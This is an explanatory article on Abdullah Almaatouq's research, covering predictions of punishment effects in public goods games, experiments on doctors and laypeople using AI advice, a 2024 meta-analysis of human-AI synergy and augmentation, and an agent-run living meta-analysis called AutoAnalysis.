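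The researchers also tried to predict welfare with punishment in the second wave's 20 new settings, using the features of the game and how groups did without punishment. They scored predictions on the same scale as the Fragile Families Challenge, where guessing the average scores 0. Their best model scored 0.53. The average forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.05, that of 53 academics scored 0.02, and no individual forecaster beat the model. Only six of the academics were recruited because they had written papers on these games. With just 20 settings to predict, the model's lead over the academics' average forecast was not quite statistically significant.

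Communication was the best predictor. When the researchers randomly shuffled which games were marked as having chat, the model's error rose by 60%. The next most important feature was whether players' money started in their own accounts or in the shared fund, and shuffling that raised the error by 18%. Punishment worked better when players could talk, perhaps because they could agree on what they expected of one another and whom to punish.

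Many of the other features mattered only in combination. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat, so a researcher who studied game length with chat could easily have disagreed with one who studied it without. Starting the money in the shared fund helped if players could withdraw any amount, but did harm if they had to leave or take all of it. The cost and strength of punishment, which researchers have studied extensively, hardly improved the predictions. They may matter little, or the model may have learned accidental patterns about them from the first wave.

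These results don't show whether a government should fine people who refuse to recycle. Almaatouq told MIT Sloan that there is a "large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings", and that a policymaker should run an integrative experiment in the setting they care about. That may be hard, since a government can rarely test hundreds of versions of a policy on thousands of people.

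## From human groups to human–AI collaboration

Almaatouq has also studied people who work with AI, again asking whether a combination outperforms its best member. Almaatouq began with two experiments, one in medicine and one on forecasting, then joined Thomas Malone and Michelle Vaccaro in combining the results of other researchers' experiments.

### Early studies of people using AI

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but doctors can prevent much of the harm if they find the damage early. Mexico has too few ophthalmologists to examine everyone at risk. In *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*, Noriega, Meizner and colleagues (2021) therefore tested an AI system that uses a photograph of the retina to determine whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Almaatouq and Pentland were among the co-authors, and the team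 built the experiment on Empirica.

Seventeen ophthalmologists who were training as retina specialists each judged 45 photographs. They judged the first 15 alone. For the other 30 they saw the AI's answer, and for about half of those they also saw its confidence and a map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced its answer. Three retina specialists settled the correct answers by majority vote. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients needing referral who were correctly identified, and specificity is the share of other patients who were correctly cleared.

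| Who judged the photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| Doctors alone | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Doctors who also saw its confidence and map | 91.5% | 79.0% |

Seeing the AI's answer seems to have helped the doctors, although some of the gain may come from practice, because they always worked alone first. They raised more false alarms with the extra information, and some said the confidence display was confusing. Noriega and colleagues describe "significant synergies" between people and AI, but the AI alone was more accurate than the average doctor in every condition, so on these figures, using the AI alone would have given a clinic the best average accuracy.

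The second experiment examined what makes people follow an AI's advice. Many researchers thought that people would trust AI more if they could see how it reached its predictions. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 participants to estimate how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some saw which information had influenced the AI, some learned the real outcome after each couple, and others got both or neither.

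The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI, much as the experiments on changeable networks had measured confidence by how far people moved towards their peers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 1 means the person adopted the AI's prediction. A weight above 1 means they went past it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

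Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while explanations had no reliable effect. Accuracy improved much less than trust did, with error falling by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the second. One reason may be that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. They went past the AI's prediction 21% of the time, compared with 8% without feedback, and moved away from it 7% of the time instead of 3%. They often went against the AI after following it on an earlier couple and finding that their own first estimate had been better. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the main results, so it is less certain than the effect on trust.

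### From a ratio to a meta-analysis

Malone is a professor at MIT Sloan and the founding director of MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence. Vaccaro was an MIT doctoral student affiliated with the center and had moved to Harvard Business School by October 2026. According to Almaatouq's CV, the 2021 grant he shared with Malone and Daniela Rus was titled "How can we create superintelligent human-computer groups?"

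A year later, a team that included Almaatouq, Malone and Vaccaro posted *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022). They proposed dividing the average performance of people working with a computer by that of the people alone or the computer alone, whichever was better. In one study of teaching mathematics, people scored 35%, the computer 51% and the two together 60%, which gives a ratio of 60/51, or 1.18. The team calculated 79 ratios from recent research. More than half were below 1, and the highest was 1.36.

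For *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, a version with a slightly different title, the team surveyed 49 researchers who had recently published on human-AI systems. Their median guess was that combining humans and AI improved performance by 20% on average, but the ratios showed an average loss of 4%.

The 2022 paper also included new experiments with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. A hundred programmers wrote code for web pages 27% faster with its help. Fifty people who could not program did about as well as the programmers, at lower cost, although neither they nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone.

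Nature Human Behaviour's published *Peer Review Information* shows how this paper became a meta-analysis. In May 2023, one referee asked for the review to cover more than the manuscript's 25 papers, all from 2021. Another liked the review but advised the authors to cut the GPT-3 work, put less emphasis on the ratio and look for features of the studies that were associated with better results. The editors had asked for the GPT-3 experiments to be repeated on other tasks, but the authors dropped them, along with the ratio, and expanded the review to 74 papers. This made the evidence much broader but removed the non-programmers, who were probably the best example of people and AI achieving something together that neither could do alone. The new review also excluded any similar studies, because it required separate scores for people alone and AI alone.

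The authors took their new concepts from research on human teams, in which "strong synergy" means that a group outperforms its best member. For this idea, the final paper cites James Larson's book *In Search of Synergy in Small Group Performance* and the 2021 room-assignment study by Almaatouq, Watts and colleagues. The revised manuscript used "weak synergy" for cases in which the combination beat only one of its two members. The referee who had liked the review objected that people also do better with Google or Word, and nobody calls that synergy, so the authors changed the terms to "human–AI synergy" and "human augmentation".

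### The 2024 results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define the two terms as follows. Human augmentation is the case in which a person working with AI outperforms the person working alone. Human–AI synergy is the case in which the combination outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. If $H$, $AI$ and $HAI$ are the performance of the person, the AI and the combination, then

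$$\text{augmentation: } HAI > H \qquad\qquad \text{synergy: } HAI > \max(H, AI)$$

The doctors who saw only the AI's answer in the Mexican trial are an example of augmentation without synergy.

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy or time, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{HAI} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

The top of the fraction is the average performance of the combination minus that of the baseline. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation and the better of the person alone and the AI alone for synergy. $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $J$, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If the combination averages 69 points, the baseline averages 73 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a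 small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Vaccaro had the idea for the study, collected the data and did the statistics, with feedback from Almaatouq and Malone. The 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. On average, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

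The second figure may be slightly too pessimistic. The researchers used each experiment's own results to decide whether the person or the AI was better, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The 2021 room-assignment study avoided this problem by identifying the best individual from earlier results. The bias is probably small where one side scored much higher than the other.

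Relative ability made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by other researchers, in which people classified different kinds of material with the help of an AI that was always 73% accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
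|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers think that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. The example fits this explanation. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, either the person or the AI, or both, would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both tasks therefore left plenty of room for improvement, but people picked the right answer much more reliably with the birds.

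The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone on decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis (g = −0.27), and somewhat better on creation tasks, such as writing text (g = 0.19). The difference between task types was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks, based on only 34 effect sizes, was not (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). The researchers suggest that creation combines work that needs human insight with routine work that AI can do. Another possibility is that AI was still bad at creating things. The combination beat AI alone by much more on creation tasks (g = 1.07) than on decision tasks (g = 0.22), while its lead over people alone was no larger. In that case, the advantage on creation tasks would shrink as AI improved.

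MIT Sloan wrote more confidently about creative work in its 2024 press release, *Humans and AI*. It gave summarising social media posts as an example of a task that collaborations often did better than humans or AI alone. Yet in one experiment described in the meta-analysis, people who wrote summaries themselves scored 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for people who edited an AI's summary and 4.7 for the AI. The release quotes Vaccaro and Malone but not Almaatouq. Vaccaro said it is sometimes best to leave "some tasks solely for humans, and some tasks solely for AI".

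Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which broadly matches Almaatouq's two earlier experiments. Much of the variation between experiments remained unexplained, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

### Rare but costly errors

A third referee objected to judging these systems by average performance at all. Hospitals and courts keep people involved partly because they worry about unusual cases, and even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. The referee expected AI to do better on average at more and more tasks, but did not think this would make human supervision pointless.

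Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and one of them does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. A person working with the AI catches the disastrous one but introduces others, so together they make 40 ordinary mistakes. Accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, so there is no synergy, but the total harm falls from the equivalent of 1,019 ordinary mistakes to 40.

The authors gave two replies. They first said that augmentation is a suitable measure where AI cannot take over completely for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and later added cases where AI "does not align with human values". This does not answer the objection, because augmentation is also an average, and comparing the combination with a person alone cannot show whether that person makes the AI safer. They also added a passage recommending measures that take into account how serious different errors are, and there they largely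 concede the objection.

The team could partly remedy the abandoned ratio by converting accuracy into odds, so that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% counted as roughly tenfold. But this still treats all mistakes as equally harmful. It is also unclear how often people catch the serious ones, since they sometimes accept an AI's suggestion without checking it.

### AutoAnalysis

The 2024 review covered few systems based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI and used AI agents to do most of the work. The researchers started in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The system then runs on a schedule:

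1. A search agent collects every paper that cites, or is cited by, a paper already in the analysis.
2. A screening agent reads the titles and abstracts and discards papers that do not qualify.
3. A reviewing agent finds and reads the full text of the rest, and decides which to include.
4. An extracting agent records the results and features of each experiment, and the system updates the averages.

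By 26 October 2026 the search had produced 15,495 records, of which 2,403 passed the first screening and 420 made it into the analysis. The agents use OpenAI models. An agent based on an Anthropic model checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in almost one paper in ten.

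The overall pattern was the same as in 2024, although hardly any of the studies were:

| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | g = 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | g = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Synergy | g = −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The lower synergy figure is not good evidence that collaboration has got worse. The confidence intervals overlap, and the new figure rises to −0.20 without the outliers. It also comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still do not test the AI alone. The true average for augmentation may be lower than the reported figure, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes.

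Unlike in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a synergy advantage for creation tasks. On their own, people and AI were about equally good at these tasks, while AI was clearly better at decisions. Explanations, which made no difference in 2024, were now associated with greater augmentation.

The most practical finding concerns division of labour, or giving people and AI different parts of a task. As of 2024, only three experiments had divided the task in advance, too few for a conclusion, but two of them had good results. In one, an AI classified the images for which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and passed the rest to people. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the other, physical therapists gave feedback on an AI's analysis of each patient, which the AI then used in its assessment.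 This approach was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.

In AutoAnalysis, experiments with some division of labour had greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). These results are only suggestive, because the researchers tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, so some would probably look important by chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether the division itself helps.

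Even with automatic updates, the analysis lags behind current AI because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers. By the time an experiment has been run, written up, reviewed and published, people are usually using newer AI than the experiment tested. The agents reading the papers are therefore probably more capable than most of the AI systems described in them. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, the 2024 results suggest that synergy will become harder to achieve when a person only reviews the AI's answer. Better ways of dividing the work could offset this, but AutoAnalysis can include experiments on them only after peer review.
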